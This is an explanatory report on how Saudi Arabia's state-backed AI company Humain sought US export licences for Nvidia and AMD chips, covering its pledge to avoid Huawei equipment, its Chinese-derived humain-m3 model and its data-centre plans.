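# Humain's pledge to follow US export controls and avoid Chinese chips

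## Why Humain needed permission from Washington

Humain is Saudi Arabia's state-backed artificial intelligence company. It builds data centres full of AI chips, sells the computing power and develops its own models, including ALLaM, a large language model for Arabic. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the most advanced chips. Since 2023, shipping such chips to Saudi Arabia has required an export licence, which is permission from the US government to send a controlled product to a named buyer abroad. The government could therefore refuse Humain the chips. In October 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given US officials detailed guarantees, including a promise never to buy equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei. In November the US approved the sale of advanced chips to Humain.

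### The company and its owners

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi prime minister, launched Humain on 12 May 2025. He chairs both the company and its parent, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which is the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. PIF's launch announcement, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), lists data centres, cloud services and AI models as the company's business. Humain would also streamline various data centre projects and buy the hardware for them.

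President Trump was due in Riyadh the next day, and PIF's publicists made use of the date. FTI Consulting, which distributes the fund's material in the United States, emailed the announcement with a note that began "As you prepare for President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia this week". The email is on public file because US law makes agents of foreign governments lodge such material with the Justice Department. Goldman (2025), in *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future*, reported the deals that followed on 13 May. Humain announced partnerships with Nvidia and its American rival AMD, a first batch of 18,000 Nvidia chips, and data centres of up to 500 megawatts over five years. (Megawatts here measure the electrical power a data centre can draw, the usual way of stating its size.)

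PIF originally owned all of Humain. In October 2025 it signed a non-binding term sheet with Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, for what Zawya reported as "a significant minority stake". They announced the deal's closing on 1 November 2026, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026) reports that PIF holds 51% and Aramco 49%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco will contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and digital assets. Amin was still chief executive in September 2026, when Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) described preparations for a public share offering with no fixed date or size.

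Two facts about Humain matter to US officials deciding on a licence. The Saudi state controls both of its shareholders, so a promise from Humain comes close to being a promise from the Saudi government. Humain also intends to provide computing power to customers abroad. The joint statement that Abdel Azim reproduces gives its aim as becoming "one of the leading exporters of AI globally". A customer in another country can use a chip that never leaves Riyadh, and much of US officials' concern is about who that customer is.

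### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations. A company that wants to sell a product abroad first looks it up on the department's control list, where the entry for AI chips is 3A090.

Whether a chip falls under that entry depends mostly on a score that BIS calls total processing performance. The score is roughly the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for the countries on BIS's list. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 16,000. A second test covers chips that score as low as 1,600 but have high performance for their size, to stop buyers from getting round the limit by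 ordering more, smaller chips.

The seller, which in Humain's case could be Nvidia or a manufacturer that builds Nvidia's chips into servers, then applies to BIS. The application identifies the buyer, the end user and the intended use, and BIS reviews it with other agencies, including the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The reviewers start from a stated policy for the destination, which may be a presumption of approval or denial. BIS can then grant the licence with or without conditions, refuse it, or return the application without a decision. The conditions may limit who can use the chips or where they can be located, or require the buyer to report on them.

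US controls still apply to the chips after their export is approved. The regulations cover re-export to a third country and transfer to a different user inside the same country, so Humain could not pass its Nvidia servers on to another Saudi company without checking whether that also needs a licence. BIS also expects sellers to vet their customers. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), a law firm's alert to clients, lists the checks BIS published in May 2025. A seller should get a certificate from the customer naming the end user and end use, and a written statement from the data centre that it has the infrastructure to run the servers. BIS wants extra scrutiny of any site above 10 megawatts, since a site of that size could train AI models for a Chinese client, and Humain's first announced programme was fifty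 times that size.

Breaching US export controls can bring fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. A foreign buyer can also be placed on the Entity List, which means American goods may go to it only under special licence. Crowell & Moring point out that BIS can list a foreign company for acting against US security interests even if it has broken no US law. Because Humain's business depends on American chips, a listing would probably hurt it more than any fine.

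Outsiders see little of this. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS responded to a commenter who had asked it to publish fuller data on its licensing decisions. It said that a statute requires it to withhold certain licensing information unless release is in the national interest, with limited exceptions for congressional committees. The public therefore learns the terms of a particular licence mainly from what the government or the companies announce.

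### Why Saudi Arabia came under the rule

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered China and Macau, so Chinese companies could still buy the chips elsewhere. A year later BIS cited credible public reporting that some were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and that others were using chips in data centres outside China without taking delivery of them.

BIS responded by extending the licence requirement, from 17 November 2023, to three broad groups of countries already listed in its regulations for other reasons, except for a few close partners. Saudi Arabia was covered because it belongs to the group that the US watches because of missile technology. The stated purpose was to prevent diversion, in which controlled chips, or the use of them, pass to someone the licence does not allow. BIS was particularly concerned about third countries "with AI commercial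 and research ties to the PRC" (the People's Republic of China).

On paper, the terms for Saudi Arabia were mild. BIS said it would generally presume approval for destinations outside the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China got no such presumption, wherever they wanted the chips delivered. But the presumption didn't guarantee approval, and the requirement let Washington review each large sale, ask for assurances and wait until it had them. Saudi Arabia wanted the requirement lifted. Janet Egan, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, told Goldman that the kingdom had been "lobbying consistently" to come off the restricted list since Trump took office.

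The 2023 rule restricted shipments of chips to Chinese customers much more firmly than it restricted remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network without ever holding them. A licence requirement applies when a chip crosses a border, and remote access involves no shipment to the customer. BIS asked cloud companies for comments on possible further rules for remote access, including a duty to identify their customers.

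### Two moves in May 2025

On 13 May 2025, while Trump was in Riyadh, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the terms Humain would face. It dropped a rule that would have limited how many US chips Saudi Arabia could buy, and it warned companies worldwide against using the main Chinese alternative.

The rule it dropped, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have capped sales of advanced American chips country by country. The Biden administration had issued it in January, and companies would have had to follow it from 15 May. BIS objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule burdened American companies and would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it. Some law firms described the rule as formally rescinded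 that day, but BIS had only announced that it would publish a regulation rescinding it and issue a replacement later.

The 18,000 chips announced in Riyadh still needed US export licences, although Goldman wrote that Trump had that day "granted" Humain increased access to American chips. The law firm O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) explained that the US had required government approval for advanced chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2023, and that withdrawing the Diffusion Rule did not lift this requirement. The withdrawal did remove the prospect of a fixed national ceiling. O'Melveny expected individual negotiations with countries to replace it, and a buyer's promises can influence such negotiations.

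The warning concerned Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips and the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, as examples of a wider class. It is not obvious how American law could reach a Chinese chip in a Saudi data centre. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Chinese companies probably designed these chips with American software, or had them made on equipment that derives from American technology. US regulations claim jurisdiction over such products even if they have never been in the United States.
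2. Someone therefore probably needed a BIS licence to send the design files to the factory, and again to send the finished chips back to the designer.
3. Unless BIS gave that permission, the chips probably came into being through a violation of US export controls.
4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item while knowing of such a violation, and in these regulations "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability.

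Publishing the guidance put companies on notice, so they could hardly plead ignorance. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, compares it with the list of aircraft that BIS published after Russia invaded Ukraine, which gave the same notice to anyone who serviced those planes. BIS officials went further, telling industry groups that a company could be liable for supplying any part that a third party builds into a server containing one of the Chinese chips, or for updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, finds the legal basis for that "unclear", since a firm that sells a part is arguably not using or servicing the chip.

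A buyer can rebut the presumption by showing that BIS authorised the chip's production, though Crowell & Moring expects this to be hard. BIS expressly exempts only buyers who obtain a chip purely to test what it can do. The warning made it risky for a company like Humain to run Huawei's Ascend chips alongside Nvidia's. It could lose the right to buy from Nvidia, and on the broad reading it would also struggle to find American firms willing to supply parts or software for its Ascend servers. These risks already existed when Amin promised never to buy from Huawei, so Humain was giving up less than the promise suggests.

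BIS softened its warning within days. In its press release of 13 May, it had declared that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates an updated release to 16 May. In the revised text, BIS only alerts industry to "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs" (integrated circuits), "including specific Huawei Ascend chips". But BIS left the guidance itself in place. The guidance had been worded in terms of risk from the start and was addressed to companies "in the United States and abroad", so the warning still covered foreign companies. Three days after the revision, Crowell & Moring still told clients that the guidance amounted to a prohibition for both American and foreign companies.

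China still accused the Trump administration of undermining the recent trade talks in Geneva, The Japan Times reported. On 21 May, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that anyone who carries out the American measures, or helps to, would be suspected of breaking China's law against foreign sanctions, which gives Beijing wide discretion to punish them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). A company that pledged to avoid Huawei to satisfy Washington was therefore taking some legal risk in China, at least if it did business there.

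## What Amin promised and what the promise leaves out

Amin made his promise about Huawei at the Future Investment Initiative, Saudi Arabia's annual investment conference in Riyadh, about five months after BIS's warning on Ascend chips. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025), published on 29 October, reported that Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees and that Amin was confident the officials would clear the chip sales. One guarantee was that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," Amin said.

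Those eight words are Amin's. The reference to buying Huawei equipment comes from the reporter's paraphrase, and other outlets changed it. TechChannel News' *US set to approve first advanced AI chip sales* says Amin ruled out Huawei "hardware". *Humain plans not to use Huawei chips to gain U.S. approval*, a rewritten account that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted, refers to Ascend chips in one paragraph and equipment in the next. A promise covering only Ascend chips would leave Humain free to buy Huawei's network switches, while one covering "Huawei tech", the phrase in Bloomberg's headline, could include software and cloud services. Bloomberg conducted the interview, so "equipment" is the best guide to what Amin meant. None of these accounts says he ruled out Chinese chips in general.

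The other guarantees are vaguer. According to MEXC, Amin said that as head of a private entity he could only assemble a "defense package" showing how Humain would secure its sites, and that the package was unlike anything else in the region. Humain is state-owned, so "private" is a loose description. Amin expected an answer soon. "We're not far away," he said, pointing to November, when the crown prince was due in Washington.

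Amin was right about the month, but his promise may have had little to do with the approval. On 18 November, Bloomberg's *MBS's Pivot to AI Hinges on Trump Deal to Import US Chips* (2025) reported that he was on his way to the White House, still trying to persuade the administration. A day later, Bloomberg's *US Plans to Approve Sale of Chips to Saudi AI Venture Humain* (2025) reported that officials would approve the sales as part of a wider AI agreement between the US and Saudi Arabia. The two governments were negotiating over volumes of chips, and Humain's assurances were one part of those negotiations.

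### Other assurances in 2025

Amin had already told Bloomberg in August that Humain was buying its chips from American companies. The Star's *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025) also reports him saying that Humain had "local regulatory approval" for Nvidia's latest chips. That presumably meant approval from Saudi regulators, and Nvidia would still have needed the American licence. By October Humain's announced chip suppliers were Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Groq, all American, so giving up Huawei did not require it to cancel any known order.

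Techreport's *Saudi Arabia's AI Ambitions Sandwiched Between US and China* reports that Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi data centre developer, both insisted that Chinese companies would not use their data centres. This assurance bears more directly on diversion than the Huawei promise, which limits only what Humain buys. Humain could keep the Huawei promise and still rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese customer. Purchases can also matter for diversion, because a Huawei product inside a data centre could give Huawei's engineers or software access to it.

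TechChannel News reports that Riyadh also promised to restrict its dealings in AI chips with Beijing, and that the head of a Saudi AI investment fund publicly offered to divest from China if the US asked. That offer was conditional and came from a different organisation, so we can infer little from it about what Humain itself must do.

### Whether the promise binds Humain

A written guarantee to officials might have legal force under export law, though a remark in an interview does not. Under the Export Administration Regulations, statements made to BIS in support of a licence application continue in effect, and whoever made them must tell BIS if their intentions change. If Humain put its Huawei promise into the papers supporting an application, buying Huawei equipment later without telling BIS could itself be a violation. BIS could also have made the promise a condition of the licence.

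Outsiders can't tell whether either happened. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the department approved the sales on 19 November under what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department added that BIS was "engaging" with the companies about those requirements and would monitor compliance. That wording suggests some details were still under discussion on the day of the approval.

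Humain's need for more chips probably constrains it more than any of this. According to MEXC, Amin told Bloomberg that he wanted 400,000 chips by 2030, more than ten times the number approved in November. Each further batch will need a licence, and officials could stop granting licences if they caught Humain buying from Huawei. This pressure works whether or not the promise is legally binding. It would weaken if Humain found other suppliers, or if an American administration stopped caring about Huawei.

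### What "equipment" covers

On a plain reading, "equipment" includes servers, storage and networking gear as well as chips. The promise therefore goes further than the earlier BIS warning, which concerned advanced Chinese chips. A company could connect thousands of Nvidia chips with Huawei switches without using a single Ascend chip, and Amin ruled that out.

Amin's promise did not mention other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon. The BIS guidance makes it risky to buy their most advanced products too, but that restraint comes from American law. His reported statements would not stop Humain from buying Chinese chips below the guidance's threshold.

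A promise not to buy also doesn't rule out renting computing power or taking over equipment that someone else bought. Humain could rent from Huawei, which opened a cloud region (a group of data centres serving local customers) in Riyadh in 2023. It could also acquire Huawei equipment through Aramco, if the computing assets that Aramco is contributing include any.

The promise also does not cover Humain's owners or the rest of the Saudi state. In December 2022, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Riyadh, the government signed a memorandum with Huawei on cloud computing and high-tech complexes in Saudi cities. Techreport mentions a broader agreement between the two countries that month, covering AI and mobile networks. It also relays a claim from unnamed sources, not officially confirmed, that Riyadh proposed keeping Chinese and American chips in separate data centres. If that is true, the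 Saudi government wanted to keep buying both, and Humain's promise would fit that plan well, because Humain would use Nvidia chips and avoid Huawei while other Saudi buyers remained free to buy from either.

Other Saudi companies have continued to work with Chinese ones, which does not break Humain's promise. Aramco has been open about using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (Kahn, 2025). *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (Dent, 2026) lists several deals from a single week in September 2026, including a partnership between the telecoms company Mobily and BytePlus to build cloud infrastructure. BytePlus belongs to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok.

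Fast Company Middle East's *Tareq Amin* lists Amin as a former vice-president at Huawei Carrier Solutions, a job he held before running Rakuten Mobile in Japan and Aramco's digital arm. He therefore knows what Huawei sells, and he would have known that Washington distrusts the company. The job is weak evidence about whether he will keep his word. He reportedly compared the licence talks to seeking US foreign investment approvals at Rakuten, which is more relevant because it shows that he had been through US security reviews before.

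### How G42 handled the same demand

G42, the United Arab Emirates' leading AI company, faced American worries about China before Humain existed. Like Humain, it is close to the state, and its chairman is the country's national security adviser. It also had much more to give up than Humain. Fortune (2024) describes extensive former links to Chinese companies, including ByteDance and the biotech firm BGI Genomics, and reports that G42 was selling its stakes in exchange for assured access to American technology.

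Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, in a deal that the US government helped to broker. Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, presented it partly as a way to get Huawei out, saying that working with Microsoft "as an alternative to Huawei" was something "we want to encourage". Kahn reports that the deal was supposed to clear the way for exports of Nvidia chips, but that both companies complained afterwards about how slowly the Commerce Department approved them.

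G42's concessions were easier to check than Humain's. An investor can show that it has sold a stake, and inspectors can see whether a company has removed its Huawei equipment. Humain was a new company promising not to start using Chinese chips, which outsiders can confirm only by continuing to check. But the Commerce Department approved both companies on the same day in November 2025, for the same number of chips. G42 had given up more and waited longer, which suggests that the change of administration and the Saudi and Emirati governments' dealings with Trump mattered more than what either company promised.

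### A Chinese model on Humain's platform

On 3 September 2026 Humain announced humain-m3, a large language model for Arabic. Humain described the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax" in the announcement, which GDN Online carried. MiniMax, an AI company based in Shanghai, had released its own flagship model, MiniMax-M3, in June with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines.

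Humain-m3 is MiniMax-M3 with further training on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic text. It has 428 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. It uses a "mixture of experts" design, so only a small part of the network works on each token. The original MiniMax-M3 uses about 22 billion parameters per token, according to NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026). Humain reported an average of 89.37% on seven Arabic benchmarks, which was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Dou's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3*. Humain offered a research preview immediately and planned to release the weights in October, under a licence that MiniMax wrote.

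Some Saudis were less open about the model's origins than Humain was. 凤凰网's *惊天大瓜！中东土豪发纯血大模型，背后底座竟是MiniMax？* (2026), a sensational article on a Chinese news site, describes a Saudi social media user who claimed the model was "100%" Saudi and hosted on Saudi servers. Within hours, researchers recognised MiniMax's parameter counts, and the user conceded the point.

In announcing the model, Humain did not say where the Arabic training took place or on whose chips. It isn't even clear who did it. "Delivered by MiniMax" suggests that MiniMax did, while 凤凰网 has the Saudi side feeding the Arabic text into a Chinese base. The answer matters for other commitments besides the Huawei promise:

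- If MiniMax trained the model on Humain's Nvidia chips, a Chinese company was using a Humain data centre, which Humain had said would not happen.
- If MiniMax trained it in China on Ascend chips, Humain paid for work done on the very hardware that BIS had warned companies worldwide not to use or finance.
- If Humain's own staff trained it in Riyadh, or MiniMax used American chips that it could lawfully rent elsewhere, neither problem arises.

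There is no public evidence for any of these over the others.

Humain keeps its Huawei promise in every case, because the promise covers equipment and a model is a very large file. That file will run on any hardware with enough memory and suitable software. Nvidia itself offers MiniMax-M3, a Chinese model, to developers as a trial service. A company can therefore buy nothing from Huawei and still run a Chinese model on every American chip it owns. American chip controls don't address this either, because bringing a Chinese model to Riyadh involves neither an American export nor a Chinese user.

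Even so, some in Washington wanted more than a ban on Chinese hardware. When the US eased access to chips, EnterpriseAM reported that the US was pressing countries such as Saudi Arabia to avoid Chinese AI technology altogether. By that standard, humain-m3 is a setback for the US. It gives MiniMax a state-backed customer and, if developers adopt the weights, makes MiniMax's model the basis for their Arabic products. In *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese analyst welcomed MiniMax M3 becoming the foundation for a foreign country's own model development.

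US officials do not appear to have responded publicly. The most direct American comment came from Dent, a former Pentagon director for the Gulf who is now at the Washington Institute think tank. She argues that officials should worry about American technology leaking to China and also about it helping to spread Chinese models and practices. She still thinks that week's Saudi announcements were good for the US overall, because most of Humain's partners are American. She recommends giving the kingdom more access in stages, with conditions that include monitoring and enforceable limits on Chinese access.

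### Amin's case for a "Switzerland" of open models

A few days after the launch, Amin explained in *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (Martin, 2026) that he wants Humain to be a marketplace for open models from everywhere, "a Switzerland for open models". Besides MiniMax, Humain has partnerships with the American developer Reflection AI and the French company Mistral, which values its deal in the hundreds of millions of euros. According to Middle East AI News, the commercial idea behind Humain Node, the platform that sells access to these models, is that customers can swap one model for another while keeping the same computing power, data and security arrangements.

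His first argument is that Humain has too few chips to build a leading model from scratch for now. It trained ALLaM on about 4,000, he said, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. His second is that open weights protect Humain from losing access. When Martin said the US had temporarily cut people off from some models, Amin replied that open weights gave Humain an answer "regardless of whatever geopolitical scenario comes our way". This argument has some merit, because an American company can switch off access to a model it hosts, but neither Washington nor Beijing can easily take back weights that Humain has already copied onto its own servers.

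Humain's neutrality is weak because it covers only software. Humain needs American chips to run any of these models at scale, and its promise about Huawei ruled out the main alternative. 华尔街见闻's *MiniMax M3"入籍"沙特，中国开源模型拿下"国家级大客户*, a Chinese commentary on the deal, concedes that most national AI projects still depend on American companies for at least one layer, such as chips or cloud services. It argues that this dependence leads governments to look for a second supplier, and that more pressure from Washington to adopt everything American will make them look harder. Models are the easiest place for Humain to find one, because using a Chinese model doesn't break the Huawei promise. But it could still hurt Humain's standing with the officials in Washington who decide on each new batch of chips.

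## What the US approved and what Humain plans to build

On 19 November 2025 the US allowed Humain to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. Humain said the same month that it might install 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, and the approval covers about 6% of that number. Humain needs many more approvals from Washington, or customers who bring their own chips and licences, to build anything close to what it has announced.

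### The approval and its conditions

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives the allowance as a chip equivalent, so Humain can presumably use it for other advanced chips, such as AMD's. The department did not explain how it calculates equivalence between different chips.

The only public conditions are the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that BIS is to monitor. The department did not name any barred customers or say how often BIS would inspect the sites. In *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, Hawkins reports that people familiar with the talks declined to elaborate on the specific conditions, but said that the wider agreements between the US and each country include terms against diverting sensitive technology to foreign adversaries.

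Licences for data centres in the United Arab Emirates give some idea of what Humain's might contain. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in early November 2025 that the company had to meet "very strict conditions" to use advanced chips there. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), export licences had also limited China's remote access to Emirati data centres. The department approved G42 and Humain together and in the same words, so Humain may well face a similar limit. If so, its licence restricts Chinese customers, which the Huawei promise does not.

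Just Security reports that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them. BIS and Humain must therefore have settled enough of the requirements within weeks for deliveries to start. G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size by July 2026.

### Which licence covers the AMD chips?

On 31 August 2026, Cisco (2026) announced that AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". The MI355X far exceeds the performance threshold in the US control list, so someone must have obtained a licence to ship it there.

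It is unclear which licence that was. The AMD chips may count towards the 35,000 equivalents, which would leave Humain less of its allowance for Nvidia's products. AMD or one of its partners may instead have obtained a separate licence. BIS keeps most licensing decisions confidential, so it could have approved more chips for Humain without announcing it.

### The UAE got easier access and Saudi Arabia did not

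Saudi Arabia had lobbied to come off the list of countries that need licences. In July 2026 the UAE got most of the way there. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which took effect on 10 July, these buyers can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
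- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

Other companies in the UAE still need a licence unless BIS adds them to the list. G42's place on the list expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and if G42 has not become a US company by then, it will have to apply to stay on the list. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

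The official reasons were mainly military and commercial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's help in the US war against Iran, its defence partnership with the US and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, called the change a "corrupt deal" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). She pointed to a 49% stake that the royal behind G42 had bought in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

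The UAE doesn't seem to have made new promises about China to get this access. Just Security found no visible concessions on the country's relationship with China or Russia. It also notes that buyers who no longer need licences don't have to meet the security conditions attached to them.

Neither Saudi Arabia nor any other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, had received the same treatment as the UAE, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). BIS continued to enforce chip licence requirements for the missile-technology group, which includes Saudi Arabia. Its November 2026 rule also requires licences for that group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

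Just Security expects Saudi Arabia to seek an arrangement like the UAE's. Even an identical arrangement would not automatically help Humain, because BIS excluded state-owned corporations from its approval of Emirati government agencies. BIS had to list G42 by name and would have to do the same for Humain.

Humain could lose business because the licensing rules for Saudi Arabia and the UAE differ. Amazon and xAI have both announced large projects with Humain in Saudi Arabia, where their chips need licences. Either company could now put the same chips in the UAE without one.

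### Humain's targets

Humain has announced several targets, and they don't fit neatly together. Some count chips and others count electrical power.

| Announced | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 18,000 GB300s to start with, and up to 500 megawatts | Five years for the 500 megawatts |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 2030 |
| 2025 | About 6 gigawatts | 2034 |
| October 2025 | 400,000 chips | 2030 |
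| November 2025 | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips, in Saudi Arabia and the US together | Three years |
| September 2026 | 3 gigawatts | None given |

The 600,000 figure may include hardware other than Nvidia chips, because EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives it as Nvidia chips "or AI infrastructure technologies". Humain also did not say how many would go to each country. Chips that stay in the US need no export licence, so Washington would have to approve fewer than 600,000 for Saudi Arabia, though the exact number is unknown.

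Amin gave Martin the 3-gigawatt figure in September 2026, saying it was what Humain had "declared". He did not raise the target further because he wanted to match construction to signed customers, since lenders ask who will buy the capacity. But he said he would build faster if the crown prince asked him to.

Amin said data centres cost the industry an average of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt to build. Three gigawatts would therefore cost $33 billion to $36 billion, probably excluding the chips. He wants outside investors and lenders to provide 70% of Humain's financing, and said Blackstone, the American investment firm, had committed $3 billion. Blackstone's commitment, Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash and the state loans described below total about $6.3 billion, less than a fifth of the cost. PIF's own money would be additional.

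### The deals so far

Humain's deal with AMD and Cisco has progressed furthest. The American Bazaar reported in November 2025 that the three companies' joint venture would start with a 100-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Its first customer appears to be Luma AI, a startup that makes video-generation models. The venture's chips went live in August 2026, but it is unclear how much of the 100 megawatts is in use. The partners plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach a total of up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

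The deals with Qualcomm and xAI have only been announced. Middle East AI News' *US approves Blackwells for G42, HUMAIN; US-Saudi summit news* describes a plan to deploy 200 megawatts with Qualcomm from 2026, supported by an engineering centre in Riyadh. The planned xAI project is 500 megawatts. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI before Musk merged it into SpaceX, so Humain is also an investor in its prospective customer.

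Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Humain announced that they would install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh, a mix of GB300s and Amazon's own Trainium chips. That is more than four times as many chips as the November approval covers. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported in August 2026 that an AWS cloud project in Saudi Arabia was ready to launch that year. That may be a separate project, since a general cloud service needs far fewer than 150,000 AI chips.

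The latest Nvidia deal, announced in October 2026, would add up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes describes two phases:

1. Humain would start installing about 6,000 Blackwell chips, drawing 14 megawatts, in the last quarter of 2026.
2. About 21,000 chips from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, would follow in mid-2027 and draw 70 megawatts. This phase still depended on final agreements.

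Humain's own cloud service would get only 20 of the 70 megawatts in the second phase. The other 50 are for an American customer, which The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. Humain hasn't said whether the 84 megawatts count towards its earlier targets or add to them.

### Loans for chips and for the grid

Few of these plans have identifiable financing. On 8 November 2026 Humain signed two loan agreements with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, worth up to $667 million in total, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), an article on an industry website. The smaller loan, up to $293 million, pays for chips drawing about 25 megawatts. That would be about 8,000 chips at the October deal's average power use per chip.

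The larger loan, up to $373 million, pays for substations, power lines and grid connections that could supply 1 gigawatt of computing. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that electricity will become harder to get than chips. A simpler explanation is that grid connections take years to build, and Humain can start on them without waiting for a US chip licence. But if the US doesn't grant the licences, Humain will have paid for far more power capacity than it can use.

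### Construction

Humain had promised to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether it did. Humain must have some working space in the kingdom, because Blackwell and AMD chips are already in use, but this does not show that either site opened on time. In May 2026, Humain executives appeared on a prominent Saudi podcast and gave few specifics about their building plans. Some listeners mocked them online, Just Security reports.

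There is better evidence of progress at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast. Humain and DataVolt have started building there, with the first 100 megawatts due in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The campus is eventually supposed to reach 1.5 gigawatts. In February 2025, before Humain existed, DataVolt and the developer of the surrounding Neom project had planned to have all of that operating by 2028, about fifteen times what the companies now expect by then.

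The war with Iran may cause more delays. Iranian drones and missiles have hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, disrupted Gulf ports and pushed up insurance costs. Just Security estimates that a six-month delay and modest increases in construction and insurance costs would probably make a data centre in the UAE less profitable than one in the US. The estimate does not cover Saudi Arabia, but Humain has to import its equipment through the same region.

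### How far 35,000 chips would go

The October deal's 84 megawatts for 27,000 chips works out to about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 35,000 approved chips would need roughly 109 megawatts, about 6% of the 1.9 gigawatts that Humain wants by 2030. They are also about 6% of the 600,000 chips, which would draw just under 1.9 gigawatts at the same rate.

This ratio is rough because the October deal mixes two generations of chip. The Blackwell phase works out at 2.3 kilowatts per chip and the Vera Rubin phase at 3.3. The approval is expressed in Blackwell chips, so the lower figure is probably the better guide, and it gives 82 megawatts. Just Security says the approved chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) puts a gigawatt at roughly 500,000 chips, which implies 70 megawatts for 35,000. All three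 estimates are between 4% and 6% of the 2030 target.

The definition of a GB300 could make a bigger difference. Nvidia uses the name for a module that joins two AI chips to an ordinary processor, but the Commerce Department referred to "chips (GB300s)". If officials meant modules, the allowance is 70,000 chips and every percentage here doubles. Both outside estimates above assume 35,000 chips.

Newer chips would probably use the allowance faster, since each does more computing than a GB300. If the department counted one Vera Rubin chip as 1.4 GB300s, the October deal alone would use up the whole allowance, leaving nothing for the 18,000 chips Humain announced first.

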